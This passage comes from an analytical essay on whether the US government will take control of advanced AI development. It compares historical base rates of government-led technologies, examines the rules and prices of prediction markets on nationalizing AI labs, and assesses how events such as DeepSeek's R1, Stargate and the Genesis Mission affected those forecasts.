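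The government's share of control showed no clear long-term decline, despite a peak around 1945. The American share of research spending among seven large economies fell from 52% in 1961 to 39% in 2020, but that comparison is rough because the earlier group included the Soviet Union and the later one China. The base rate needed no obvious correction for changes in either share.

The adjusted estimates therefore run from 20% to 32%. They are conditional on someone building AGI and leave out most of what is known about today's labs and governments. The calculation was explicitly exploratory, and its adjustments deserve less confidence than the overall rate. The rates for war and peace differ by 15 percentage points, but with so few cases, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 17 points. The rates for expensive and cheaper technologies differ by 13 points, and chance would typically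 produce a gap of about 20. Both effects are plausible, but this list can't establish either.

### How far the answer depends on the list

The 27.5 cases are not a random sample of technologies like AGI. The list includes the Standard Model of particle physics but not relativity, quantum mechanics, CRISPR gene editing or the F-35 fighter. Its entries also vary widely in breadth, since one is "nanotechnology" and another is a particular method for extending the range of hosts that a virus can infect. Even if the sample were random, the uncertainty range around 28% would run from about 15% to 47%.

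Some of the classifications are also debatable. The list recorded no government control over the decoding of the human genome, although the US government initiated the Human Genome Project and paid for much of it. It classified the airplane as private because the Wright brothers had no government affiliation, even though the government later played a large role in aviation. By the same logic, AI might already count as private because of who invented neural networks decades ago, whatever the government does now.

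Changing a few entries has a moderate effect on the overall rate:

- Counting the human genome as government-controlled raises it from 28% to 32%.
- Counting the airplane as well raises it to 35%.
- Removing the synthetic virus from the original list lowers it to 25%.
- Adding CRISPR as private and the F-35 as government-controlled gives 29%.

The adjustments are more sensitive to how single cases are classified. If the human genome counts as government-controlled, the peacetime rate rises from 19% to 28%, and the gap between the wartime and peacetime rates shrinks by more than half.

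Changing the kind of technology has a much larger effect. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025) sorted a new list of 35 American innovations into five groups. It counted a project as government-led if the government decided when to start and stop development and also acquired the result.

| Group of American innovations | Government-led |
|---|---|
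| Projects costing more than 0.1% of GDP | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% |
| Dual-use technologies | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Historically significant AI models | 23% |

With all five groups weighted equally, the statistical model gave a 59% chance that the government would lead the development of advanced AI, with a 90% interval from 21% to 88%. That is more than double the 28% from the earlier list.

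The difference arises partly because the new list left out foreign inventions. The earlier list included the automobile, dated to 1886, which German engineers invented and the US government had no chance to control. Such cases belong in the list unless the question assumes that AGI will be American, and removing them automatically raises the government's share.

The new list also added very expensive projects. In the past, almost only governments could spend 0.1% of GDP (about $29 billion in 2024) on one project. The $500 billion Stargate plan suggests that private companies now can too, so the 78% for this group is probably a poor guide to AI. The group of past AI models is closer in subject, but most were far cheaper and posed much less of a security problem than AGI would. RAND, a research organization, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering,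 and also found no perfect analogue.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney also showed their data to six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The participants estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system that makes AI research ten times faster, assuming that someone in the United States built one by the end of 2035. The average was 34%, with 28% among the forecasters and 40% among the experts. The historical data led eight participants to raise their estimates, mostly by small amounts. Participants' initial estimates were quite accurate predictors of their final ones.

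### From 28% to 11%

The historical rate of 28% is two and a half times the 11.2% chance that Metaculus forecasters gave in October 2025 to a government project building the first AGI. The gap for the United States alone is larger, because the Metaculus question covers every government and the 28% covers only the American one. If forecasters gave China's government 3%, for example, about 8% would be left for the United States.

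What forecasters know about AI today could explain the gap between the historical rate of 28% and the 11.2% forecast. Forecasters who start from the historical rate should end up at about 11.2% if that knowledge is three times as likely in a world where a private developer builds AGI first as in one where a government does. A 28% chance corresponds to odds of 0.39 to 1, and an 11.2% chance to odds of 0.13 to 1, which is about a third as much.

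A ratio of three is fairly modest, given that private labs are far ahead of any government laboratory and AGI may arrive before Congress has organized anything. Four of the 11 workshop participants cited the last point as a reason for a lower estimate. But someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner should give the labs' lead less weight, since in his scenario they stay ahead until the government steps in. Anyone who starts from 59% needs a ratio of more than 11 to reach the Metaculus figure, which is much harder to justify.

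Differences in definition could also explain a lot of it. If the Pentagon hired a lab to build AGI, decided when training started and stopped, and received the finished model, that would count as government control under both historical lists. The Metaculus question is less clear about contractors.

In the past, government employees completed most of the technologies that the government controlled, so leaving out those that contractors completed lowers the 2024 base rate only from 28% to 22%. But participants in the workshop for *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* expected AI to be different. Their 34% estimate consisted of 14% for a consortium of several labs, 9% for a single private contractor, 4% for a government laboratory, 4% for a company nationalized partway through the work, and 3% for a company acting under legal compulsion.

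The workshop's estimate falls from 34% to 8%, below the Metaculus figure, if only the government laboratory and the nationalized company count. The estimate is 22% if a government-led consortium also counts.

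## Late 2024: markets on the nationalization of AI companies

The workshop participants expected most government-led projects to leave the labs privately owned. But around the end of 2024, traders in several Manifold markets gave fairly high odds that the US government would take over a lab. The most carefully written of these markets is *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* (2024), which the forecaster Nathan Young opened on 9 December.

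Young's market consists of twelve bets, one on hard and one on soft nationalization for each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, any other frontier AI company, and any frontier AI company at all. A bet resolves "yes" if the event happens by 1 January 2030. If the answer is still unclear 30 days after that date, the bet resolves "no".

Young's rules closely resemble a list of government powers in *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024), a post published that August. Two of Young's three categories of control share their names with headings in the post, and one rule uses the post's term "total nationalization", although the rest of Young's page uses "hard nationalization".

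### What counts as hard nationalization

A company passes Young's hard test if the federal government acquires majority ownership and voting rights. The government could buy all the shares, turn the company into a state-owned enterprise by law or by a national security directive, or absorb it into an agency.

A company can also pass without a change of owner if the government exercises comprehensive control, "such as if most of the following hold":

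- All staff become federal employees with security clearances.
- The government appoints the executives or has to approve them.
- All of the company's research and intellectual property is classified and belongs to the government.
- The government is the only legal distributor of the company's products.

"Most" of four conditions means at least three, which is a demanding test. Fannie Mae would have met one of them when the government took control of it in 2008. Its regulator assumed the powers of the board and the shareholders and replaced the chief executive, but the Treasury received only the right to buy 79.9% of the common stock, the staff did not become federal employees, and nobody classified the company's work. General Motors would have passed easily in 2009 because the government owned about 60% of it, even though officials left most business decisions to the managers.

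The words "such as" might still let Young count a case like Fannie Mae. Many people would expect it to count. The background notes to Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* use the takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as their example of nationalization.

Young's rules also cover a company's successors, including any entity formed by a merger involving its core AI team. If the government forced OpenAI and Anthropic to merge into one state laboratory, the hard bets on both would resolve "yes".

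### Two categories out of three

Soft nationalization requires direct federal oversight of a company in at least two of three categories. One item is enough to satisfy a category.

| Category | Items, any one of which is enough |
|---|---|
| Governance | Permanent government liaisons with broad oversight authority; two or more voting board seats for government appointees; federal approval of executive appointments |
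| Operations | Federal licenses for large training runs; permits for large amounts of computing; government approval of contracts above $10 million a year, of foreign customers, or of deployment to government or military customers; security clearances for researchers working on specified capabilities; federal cybersecurity rules stricter than the industry's standard ones; sharing of research with federal agencies before its release |
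| Finance | Special government shares with a veto over major decisions; government ownership of more than 25% of voting shares; a cap on private investors' profits, or compulsory profit-sharing with the federal government |

Hard nationalization also counts as soft nationalization, so the soft odds should never be lower than the hard odds. A 5 percent non-voting stake, like the one Kalash recommends, does not meet any of the criteria in the table.

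*Soft Nationalization* describes three imaginary futures, with low, medium and high government control, which make a good test of these rules:

- **Low:** China and Saudi Arabia lure away American researchers with salaries in the tens of millions. The United States restricts where key researchers can work and travel, pays for more joint research, and places permanent liaisons in the labs. At most this satisfies the governance category, so the soft bets resolve "no".
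- **Medium:** American intelligence agencies learn that China is developing swarms of autonomous drones. The government requires security clearances and permits for advanced chips, and puts its representatives on the labs' boards. If each lab gets at least two of them, the soft bets resolve "yes".
- **High:** A biotech startup's AI turns out to be able to design viruses that target particular people. The government buys out the shareholders and moves the staff into a federal agency. This is hard nationalization, though the startup might not qualify as a frontier AI company.

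The low-control case is only narrowly a "no". If the liaisons had broad enough authority, one strict cybersecurity rule would change it to a "yes".

The rules also have two drafting problems. The soft rule mentions only OpenAI, although Young evidently meant it to cover every company on the list. The finance category does not specify who must impose the profit cap. OpenAI capped its own investors' returns at the time, so a very literal reader could say it had met one category before the market opened. The reference to federal oversight makes that reading weak, but a trader who had bet on "yes" would have a reason to argue for it.

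### Nine months with almost no movement

The market's odds hardly changed between early January and mid-September 2025:

| Company | Soft, 3 January | Soft, 13 September | Hard, 3 January | Hard, 13 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier AI company | 78% | 78% | 45% | 47% |
| OpenAI | 49% | 49% | 21% | 21% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 39% | 39% | 19% | 19% |
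| xAI | 55% | 56% | 30% | 30% |
| Other frontier AI firm | 62% | 64% | 39% | 39% |

Between 3 January and 13 September, the Manifold market grew from seven traders to nine. Its volume rose by only 735 mana, from 7,539 to 8,274, over as many as twelve bets.

Someone, presumably Young, had also subsidized the market heavily, which enlarged the pools behind the prices. With few traders and small bets, the old prices stayed in place. Some may never have reflected traders' opinions much, since Manifold normally starts bets of this kind at 50%, almost exactly where soft nationalization stood for OpenAI and Anthropic.

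The definition of the companies changed more than the odds did. In early January, "other AI firm" had no definition, and one commenter asked whether Palantir, a data-analysis company with large defense contracts, would qualify. Later rules describe companies whose models have more than 1 trillion parameters, cost more than $10 million in computing to train, and need more than 10²⁴ operations. The rules don't make clear whether a model has to meet all three conditions. The last is only a hundredth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. Manifold's odds of soft nationalization of another firm were 64% in June 2025, two points higher than in January, although the narrower definition should have lowered them or left them unchanged.

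### A market that counts a government lab

Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized* has much shorter rules. It resolves "yes" if leading news networks or the government describe an event as a nationalization. It also resolves "yes" if the US government creates a project that becomes the country's leading AI lab, as of when the project takes the lead. A relationship like the one between the government and its military contractors does not count.

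This market would resolve "yes" for either a takeover of a company or a successful state AGI project. If the Energy Department built its own laboratory and overtook every private company without interfering with any of them, the market would resolve "yes", but all of Young's bets could resolve "no".

The markets can also disagree in the opposite direction, because one excludes contractors. Lockheed Martin is a private company, but employees on its classified projects need security clearances, and Pentagon contract officials have permanent offices at some of its plants. An AI lab in that position might satisfy Young's operations and governance categories. The Boeing-like arrangement that Aschenbrenner described could therefore count as soft nationalization in one market and be specifically excluded from the other.

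On 17 January 2025, the market on the first nationalization had three traders and a volume of about 73 mana. Its prices, read as cumulative odds, were 10% by 2025 and by 2026, 20% by 2027, and 31% by 2028, 2029 and 2030. The price was 50% for every year from 2031 to 2035 and for "later or never".

Probably nobody had bet on the later years, and 50% was the starting price. Taken literally, these prices would mean that nationalization had no chance of first happening in 2029 or 2030 but a 19% chance in 2031. Manifold showed the same odds on 23 February.

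The same January page also showed prices for three other markets on similar events. They appear below, along with the 2030 price from the market on the first nationalization and Young's hard bet from two weeks earlier.

| Event | Deadline | Price, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard nationalization of any AI company (Young) | 1 January 2030 | 45% |
| First nationalization of an AI lab in the US | 2030 | 31% |
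| Nationalization of a top US AI lab | 2030 | 42% |
| Nationalization of a frontier lab by the US or UK | 2035 | 44% |
| Nationalization of OpenAI, or use of the DPA on it | Mid-2030 | 32% |

Manifold's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?* (2023) opened in August 2023 and runs until the end of 2030. In June 2026 the price tracker CoinRithm listed 39 forecasters for it and 12 for Young's market.

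The market on OpenAI combines two very different events, hard nationalization and an order under the DPA. Young's traders gave a 21% chance to hard nationalization of OpenAI by the start of 2030, which leaves 11 points for an order under the DPA alone and for the extra six months. That may be reasonable if the government has to issue a priority order, but it looks far too low if a compulsory survey like the one in 2023 is enough.

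### Whether the company odds fit together

Young's odds for "any company" should be consistent with those for the individual companies. The chance of at least one hard nationalization can't be lower than the highest single figure, which was 39% for "other frontier AI firm" in September 2025. It would equal 39% only if an unnamed firm were also nationalized in every case where a named company was.

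If the cases were independent, the chance that all five company bets resolve "no" would be the product of their separate chances of "no":

0.79 × 0.75 × 0.81 × 0.70 × 0.61 ≈ 0.20

That leaves about an 80% chance of at least one hard nationalization. The market price was 47%, much closer to 39% than to 80%, so traders were in effect assuming the cases are correlated.

The same question opened on Metaculus on 21 December 2024 as *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024). With two forecasters, it showed 75% for soft and 40% for hard nationalization of any company in October 2025. Those totals are close to Manifold's, but most of the odds for individual companies were about half of Manifold's or less. The odds were 25% for soft and 12% for hard nationalization of OpenAI, and 12% and 3% for Google DeepMind.

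| Odds for any company | Shown | If companies were independent | Lowest consistent figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, hard | 47% | 80% | 39% |
| Manifold, soft | 78% | 98% | 64% |
| Metaculus, hard | 40% | 43% | 16% |
| Metaculus, soft | 75% | 75% | 34% |

The two sets of hard odds imply takeovers of different numbers of companies. On Manifold, the odds for the five companies add up to 134%, so traders expected an average of 1.34 of the five bets to resolve "yes". The chance of at least one "yes" was 47%, so if there were any, the average number would be 1.34 ÷ 0.47, or nearly three. On Metaculus, the same calculation gives 0.53 ÷ 0.40, or about 1.3.

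Manifold's prices therefore fit a government that takes over several labs at once, perhaps by forcing them to merge. That would make sense if the reason were national security, because the labs have similar models and a spy could steal from any of them. The Metaculus odds fit the takeover of a single lab, which would make sense if the company were failing, as General Motors was, or in a dispute with the government. Two forecasters and nine traders are too few to show which scenario is more likely.

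Soft nationalization should affect the labs more uniformly. A law requiring federal licenses for large training runs would apply to all the leading labs, so they would all meet the criteria for the operations category at once. Yet the Metaculus forecasts of soft nationalization look exactly as if each company's outcome were independent of the others. The forecasters probably considered each company separately, without working out what their answers implied together.

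The odds in different markets are also hard to reconcile. The chance that the US or UK nationalizes a frontier lab by 2035 was 44%, only two points above the 42% for a top US lab by 2030. Those two points had to cover five more years, any frontier labs that aren't "top" ones, and a second country, whose government could plausibly be involved because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. If the 42% was right, there was a 58% chance that no top US lab would be nationalized by the end of 2030, and in that case the chance of any of the additional events was only about one in 29. That is very low, even for a trader who believes that the government will act by 2030 or not at all.

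Young's 47% for hard nationalization also looks high next to similar questions. In September 2025, a Manifold market with nine traders gave a 23% chance that the US government would take ownership or control of a major AI lab before 2029. Young's market had a deadline one year later but used a much stricter definition of control. In November 2025, a related question listed on a Metaculus page by will_aldred (2024) showed a 20% chance that the government would take control of any US AI company or project before 2029.

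Manifold's *Will a public USA company be nationalized by EOY 2040?*, which excludes banks, is a looser comparison. It stood at 30% in October 2025, with 36 traders. Young's odds are technically consistent with this, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no publicly traded shares. But it would be odd if nationalization were more likely among a few AI companies in about four years than among all listed companies outside banking in fifteen.

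### How much of the 78% is regulation

Ordinary regulation could satisfy much of Young's soft checklist. *Soft Nationalization* gives American precedents for many of the items. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has resident inspectors at nuclear plants, a role similar to that of permanent liaisons. Arms exporters need a license for foreign sales, and many defense contractors must follow federal cybersecurity rules and report breaches. Licenses for training runs would be new, but drug companies already need federal approval to sell a medicine.

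A privately owned nuclear plant would probably pass an equivalent test, though hardly anyone would call it nationalized. It needs a federal license to operate and has to follow federal security rules, which would satisfy the operations category, and its resident inspectors could satisfy the governance category.

Regulation is less likely to satisfy the finance category, since governments don't normally get vetoes or large blocks of shares by regulating a company. A special tax on AI profits might count as compulsory profit-sharing, but Cheng and Katzke treat the two as different policies. This makes little difference to the result, because meeting the governance and operations categories is enough to satisfy the checklist.

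Other question writers deliberately excluded regulation. Manifold's *Will an American presidential candidate in 2028 run on a platform* covers proposals to nationalize or pause AGI. It excludes support for government approval of models before their commercial release, unless the government also claims ownership of them. Manifold's *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* likewise excludes oversight limited to regulatory compliance, investigations and the ordinary enforcement of laws and contracts.

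Traders had good reason to expect that at least one company would satisfy the operations category. In June 2026, Metaculus showed an 85% chance that the United States would pass a law requiring cybersecurity around AI models before 2030. Such a law might not be stricter than the industry's existing rules, but any of several other items would satisfy the category. If the category is nearly certain to be satisfied, the soft bet depends mostly on whether the government places officials with broad and permanent authority in a lab, or does something else from the other two categories.

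The 78% also includes the doubtful 47% for hard nationalization, which leaves only 31 points for soft nationalization alone. Those 31 points are 58% of the 53% chance that no company is fully taken over. If the chance of hard nationalization were 20% and the 58% stayed the same, the soft figure would fall only to about 67%. So the soft odds can be high even if a takeover is unlikely, and much of them may reflect regulation that gives officials far less than substantial control.

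The checklist could also miss real government control. A reader of *Soft Nationalization* wondered whether the government could use informal, unannounced means to get as much power over a lab's decisions as hard nationalization would give it. Executives might follow private requests because they wanted contracts or feared an investigation. Young's market would probably resolve "no" in that case, because it resolves on official documents, company filings, court records and reputable news reports.

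## 2025: what DeepSeek's release and the Genesis Mission did to the odds

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming, and anyone could download its weights for free. The next day, at the White House, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate, a project that was to spend $500 billion over four years. Investors reacted to R1 on 27 January, when Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing almost $600 billion of its value, and many other technology shares fell too.

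Rivalry with China is central to Aschenbrenner's argument, so anyone persuaded by it had a reason to expect higher odds after DeepSeek released R1. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The United States founded NASA within a year of Sputnik's launch in 1957, so the comparison suggests that a large government programme might follow.

### The odds before and after R1

Dated copies of Manifold pages show how little the odds of a takeover changed.

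| Event | Before R1 | Soon after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalization of a top US lab by 2030 | 42% (17 Jan) | 42% (31 Jan) | 42% (23 Feb) |
| Nationalization of OpenAI, or use of the DPA on it, by mid-2030 | 32% (17 Jan) | 31% (31 Jan) | 31% (23 Feb) |
| Nationalization of a frontier lab by the US or UK by 2035 | 44% (17 Jan) | 44% (31 Jan) | 45% (23 Feb) |
| First nationalization of a US lab by 2030 | 31% (17 Jan) | 31% (31 Jan) | 31% (23 Feb) |
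| Hard nationalization of any AI company by 2030 (Young) | 45% (3 Jan) | – | 47% (26 June) |
| Soft nationalization of any AI company by 2030 (Young) | 78% (3 Jan) | – | 78% (26 June) |
| "Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029 | 40% (16 Dec) | 35% (31 Jan) | – |

The first four prices moved by at most one point in five weeks. Manifold advertises that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability, so a one-point change is too small to interpret. The hard odds in Young's quiet Manifold market rose only two points in almost six months, and they did not change after the government took a stake of about a tenth in the chipmaker Intel in August.

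Even weak evidence should have moved the prices further. A 42% chance corresponds to odds of 0.72 to 1. Suppose a Chinese success like R1 is 1.2 times as likely if the US government will nationalize a top lab as it is if the government won't. The odds then rise to 0.87 to 1, a chance of about 46%. If R1 was a Sputnik moment and the ratio was 1.5, the chance rises to 52%.

Manifold's odds of an American "Manhattan Project" fell from 40% to 35%, with four new traders and 1,478 mana of trades. The shorter time left for the project to happen explains about one of those five points. Five of the six and a half weeks between the two copies of the market page came before R1's release, so traders may have pushed the odds down before then.

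### Why the odds of a takeover stood still

Traders may have thought R1 had little to do with a government takeover. R1 showed that a Chinese company could come close to the best American models with fairly modest resources, and seizing OpenAI would not change that. Tighter export controls on chips were a more obvious response. Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industries and told them to concentrate on competing, which made a takeover seem unlikely.

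Another possible explanation is that the news had opposite effects that cancelled out. R1 could have made officials more afraid of China but also made a takeover look less useful, because a rival that can copy frontier models cheaply would soon catch up with a nationalized lab too. Suppose traders had put the chance of serious alarm in Washington at 60%, and the chance of a takeover after such alarm at 70%. Multiplying the two gives 42%. If R1 raised the first figure to 70% and lowered the second to 60%, the result would still be 42%. However, it would be quite a coincidence for the effects to cancel exactly in several markets at once.

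Stargate may have mattered more than R1. The president had endorsed an enormous, privately funded building programme, which made a government programme seem less necessary. This explains the fall in the Manhattan Project market better than the steady prices elsewhere. The trader on Manifold who suggested that the government might link the companies' data centers instead treated their purchases of chips and power as the first step toward a government project.

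The simplest explanation for the unchanged odds is that hardly anyone was trading. That is certainly true of the market on the first nationalization of a US lab, where Manifold showed the same three traders and 73 mana in late February as in January. Nobody had bet in between, so the price is not evidence of how traders understood R1. The number of trades in the other takeover markets is unknown for those weeks, but prices on quite different subjects didn't move either. For example, Manifold put the chance that AI would receive legal rights or protection from abuse somewhere in the United States before 2035 at 36% on both 17 and 31 January. If the takeover odds alone had stayed the same while other prices moved, it would be easier to conclude that traders had considered the news and dismissed it.

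A busier market shows that traders can react strongly to news about nationalization. On 1 February 2026, Manifold's *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* had 88 traders and a price of 21% for control before 2030. Its price chart has a label showing a 15-point rise when Aschenbrenner's essays were published in June 2024, but no label for DeepSeek. This is weak evidence that DeepSeek had a smaller effect. Somebody chooses which events to mark, though a 15-point change would have been hard to overlook.

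The difference may be that Aschenbrenner explicitly predicted government control of AGI, so a trader who read the essays could apply them directly to the question. With R1, a trader had to infer that a Chinese model would frighten Americans, and that this fear would lead the government to take over one particular company.

The 21% price also shows that traders paid little attention to definitions. Under this market's rules, the government's control of OpenAI has to be dominant but not complete. Credible reports that the government consistently directs the chief executive's major decisions, or successfully pressures the executive toward its own objectives, are enough. Copying OpenAI's technology without permission or shutting the company down by force also counts, and any of these actions would count if a state government took them. An ordinary contract or an FBI raid as part of an investigation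 would not.

These rules are much looser than Young's test for hard nationalization. Yet traders in Young's market also gave OpenAI a 21% chance in September 2025, with nearly the same deadline. Any takeover that passed Young's test would almost certainly count here, so the looser market should have had the higher price. One trader argued that the government never took official control of a social media company because it didn't need to. That is a good reason to expect a low price in Young's market and a higher one in a market that counts successful pressure.

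### Movements that the copies can miss

These copies would look the same even if the odds of nationalizing a top lab had jumped from 42% to 60% on 27 January and returned to 42% by 31 January. Such a jump is plausible in a thin market, where one trader can push the price up in a minute and another can earn mana by pushing it back the next day.

A stored copy of a market page can also show prices older than the copy's date. A copy of Carlini's Manifold market stored on 18 December 2025 shows six traders and 34% for "by 2026", but a copy from three days earlier already shows seven traders and 8%, so the later copy must contain older prices. The same could be true of some copies from January 2025, so a price recorded on 31 January might predate R1.

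The Metaculus data are no more informative about those weeks. On Anthony's question, the median launch date moved six months earlier between the end of December 2024 and the end of October 2025. R1 may have alarmed forecasters, but the shift could also reflect the large amount of other AI news in those ten months or the 18 people who joined the question.

The same median had moved further before R1. An undated version of Anthony's question, presumably from earlier in 2024, had 70 forecasters and a median of 10 April 2029. By the end of December there were 71 forecasters, and the median was nearly 11 months earlier. That change apparently came from one new forecaster, perhaps with a few revisions by others, and was almost twice as large as the change over the next ten months. The median could therefore easily have moved six months without DeepSeek's release.

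### Six months for Congress to find $50 billion

The largest fall was in the Manifold market on whether Congress would fund a Manhattan Project-style AI initiative by 30 June 2025. The price fell from 32% on 31 January to 8% on 23 February. The shorter time left before the deadline explains only about four of those 24 percentage points.

Two events in late January could explain the rest. On 22 January, two months after the commission's proposal, the market's creator added a threshold of "$50-100 billion+". Anyone who had bought "yes" on the chance that the Energy Department would get a few billion dollars now held a bet on a far less likely outcome.

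The lower end of the range, $50 billion, was 1.7 times the inflation-adjusted cost of the entire Manhattan Project. As a share of GDP, $50 billion to $100 billion is about 0.17% to 0.34%, a little less than the Manhattan Project's share in its most expensive year. The threshold is a defensible reading of "comparable", but stating it at the start would have been much fairer to traders.

The other event was Stargate. A trader decided that the president's involvement looked like publicity and sold 465 mana of "yes" shares, almost a tenth of all the trading Manifold had recorded in the market by 10 April.

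The same trader then bought back 18 mana's worth, reasoning that Congress might still add public money to a joint effort. The trader also pointed out that Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic were missing from Stargate and would probably announce similar projects. The trader thought a sensible strategy for the military would be to let companies build the infrastructure and step in halfway through.

If that is right, Stargate made a government project less likely by June 2025 without making it less likely by 2030. It could have lowered the odds in the market on Congress a lot while hardly moving the long-dated takeover markets. The size and timing of the trader's sale are the best direct evidence that Stargate affected anyone's bets. But Stargate and the new threshold came within about a day of each other, so their effects on the sale can't be separated. If the 32% was really the price on 31 January,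 traders took more than a week to react fully to either one.

After February, the price should have fallen steadily as the deadline approached. If the 8% price on 23 February was right, and the chance of Congress acting on any given day stayed the same for the remaining 127 days, that daily chance was about 0.066%. The last column shows the price this would imply on later dates.

| Date | Price | Traders | Volume in mana | Price implied by the deadline |
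|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | 8% | – | – | 8% |
| 10 April | 8% | 10 | 4,935 | 5.2% |
| 15 April | 4% | 11 | 5,998 | 4.9% |
| 24 May | 5% | 13 | 6,101 | 2.4% |

The Manifold price stayed at 8% for almost seven weeks, when it should have drifted down to about 5% as the deadline approached, and then halved in five days. The market gained one trader and 1,063 mana of volume in those five days, so probably someone new noticed that the price was out of date and corrected it. By late May two more traders had joined and the price had risen to 5% with only about 100 mana of further bets, although the deadline alone should have brought it down to about 2%.

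The market's odds of a national AI project halved between 10 and 15 April. That could have happened without a speech, a vote or any other news from Washington, though a reader who saw only the prices might have assumed there was some.

Congress approved nothing close to $50 billion for such a project by 30 June, so the market should have resolved "no" under its rules, even if secret budgets later came to light. The tax and spending law that Trump signed on 4 July, four days after the deadline, gave the Energy Department $150 million, or 0.3% of the lower threshold, for AI models and a shared computing system for science.

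The history of chip subsidies suggests that even 8% was too high. Congress authorized subsidies for semiconductor factories in January 2021 but didn't provide the money, about $53 billion, until August 2022, even though both parties broadly supported them. An AI project of at least that size would have had to go from an advisory commission's recommendation to a signed law in seven months.

### What the Genesis Mission created

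On 24 November 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14363, published four days later in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order put the Energy Department in charge of a national effort to use AI in scientific research.

Its main product is a computing platform that joins the national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025). The platform is meant to work as a closed loop in which an AI model proposes an experiment, an automated laboratory carries it out, and the model uses the results to propose the next one. The goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025).

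The Genesis Mission order, in the text given by Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and notes that the wartime project was a basis for the Energy Department and its laboratories. The comparison is partly about lineage, since Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, which built the bomb, are among the laboratories now working on AI. *Under Secretary Gil’s Letter to the Community* also compares the mission to the Apollo programme.

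McKenzie (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* that members of the administration were also comparing the two in scale. That comparison is much harder to defend than one of urgency, because an executive order can't appropriate money. In November 2025 the mission had only the money Congress had already given the department, and any more would have to come from Congress.

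In July 2025, months before the Genesis Mission, Epoch AI noted that the Energy Department was repeatedly comparing AI to the Manhattan Project. A market that resolved on officials' wording could have resolved "yes" before the mission existed.

On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, announced commitments of more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission. More than 15 agencies were to contribute research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Dahlkamp (2026), in *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*, described the commitments as part of a wider push to steer federal science funding toward research that uses AI. Some of the $5 billion may therefore be money that agencies would have spent on science anyway, though more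 of it now goes to projects that use AI.

### Whether it counted

There were no grounds for resolving any of the open questions on a takeover "yes". The Genesis Mission did not give the government shares, voting rights or managers in any frontier lab. In December 2025 the Energy Department signed collaboration agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, but the companies kept control of their models. The market on the first nationalization of a US lab can also resolve "yes" if a government project becomes the country's leading AI lab, but the mission was not close to becoming that.

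The questions about an AGI project were closer in subject to the Genesis Mission. The main obstacle to counting the mission under Anthony's question on Metaculus is its aim. It uses AI to make discoveries in fields such as energy and materials, which doesn't require a system that matches people across most intellectual work. The best argument for counting it is that models trained to run scientific experiments might turn out to be a step toward AGI, but that wouldn't make the mission a project to build AGI.

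The question was still open on 26 July 2026, and its median launch date was three months later than before the Genesis Mission, according to Metaculus. Only two forecasters had joined in those nine months. At the least, forecasters as a group did not treat Trump's order as the launch they were forecasting, or as a sign that one was about to follow.

The stricter Manifold market was even further from meeting its conditions. It requires a trillion dollars, and the commitments came to $5 billion, or half a percent of that. Much of the $5 billion was not for computing.

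The Genesis Mission has the first of Epoch AI's three features of a national project, because the US government initiated it. It lacks the second, the consolidation of private computing power. Its platform brings together federal supercomputers, and the much larger private clusters remain with their owners.

The third feature is the scale of investment in computing. Epoch AI uses about $122 billion a year in today's economy for the Manhattan Project's peak. It uses all of NASA's budget at the time for Apollo, which was 0.8% of GDP, or about $244 billion. If the Genesis agencies spent $5 billion in a single year, all of it on computing, that would be about 4% of the Manhattan figure and 2% of the Apollo one.

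Stargate's planned $500 billion, spread evenly over four years, comes to $125 billion a year, about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project at its peak. But private companies started and control Stargate, while the government's own 2025 project, the Genesis Mission, had no comparable funding.

Epoch AI projected that if existing trends continued, the cost of AI hardware in the United States would average about $230 billion a year over the following years, close to Apollo's share of GDP. The government wouldn't have to find all of that money for a national project if it could combine the companies' hardware. Epoch estimated that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power.

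With Apollo-scale investment as well, the project could train a model using about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4 by the end of 2027, roughly two years ahead of the existing trend. It would need the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips and 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Epoch thought the government could use the DPA to give the project priority for generating equipment.

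Epoch said it wasn't predicting any of this, but its estimate shows what forecasters should watch for. An order pooling the companies' computing clusters would be strong evidence of a Manhattan Project for AI, even if Congress had approved no money for it, while a new federal platform for scientists is little evidence of one.

### Carlini's question after Genesis

The Genesis Mission came closest to satisfying Carlini's question, which doesn't require AGI as the aim and has a threshold of only $10 billion. Yet the market odds of "by 2026" fell from 34% in July 2025 to 8% on 15 December, three weeks after Trump launched the mission.

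| Copy | Traders | Volume in mana | By 2026 | By 2027 | By 2028 | By 2029 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2025 | 5 | 100 | 34% | 49% | 54% | 60% | 75% |
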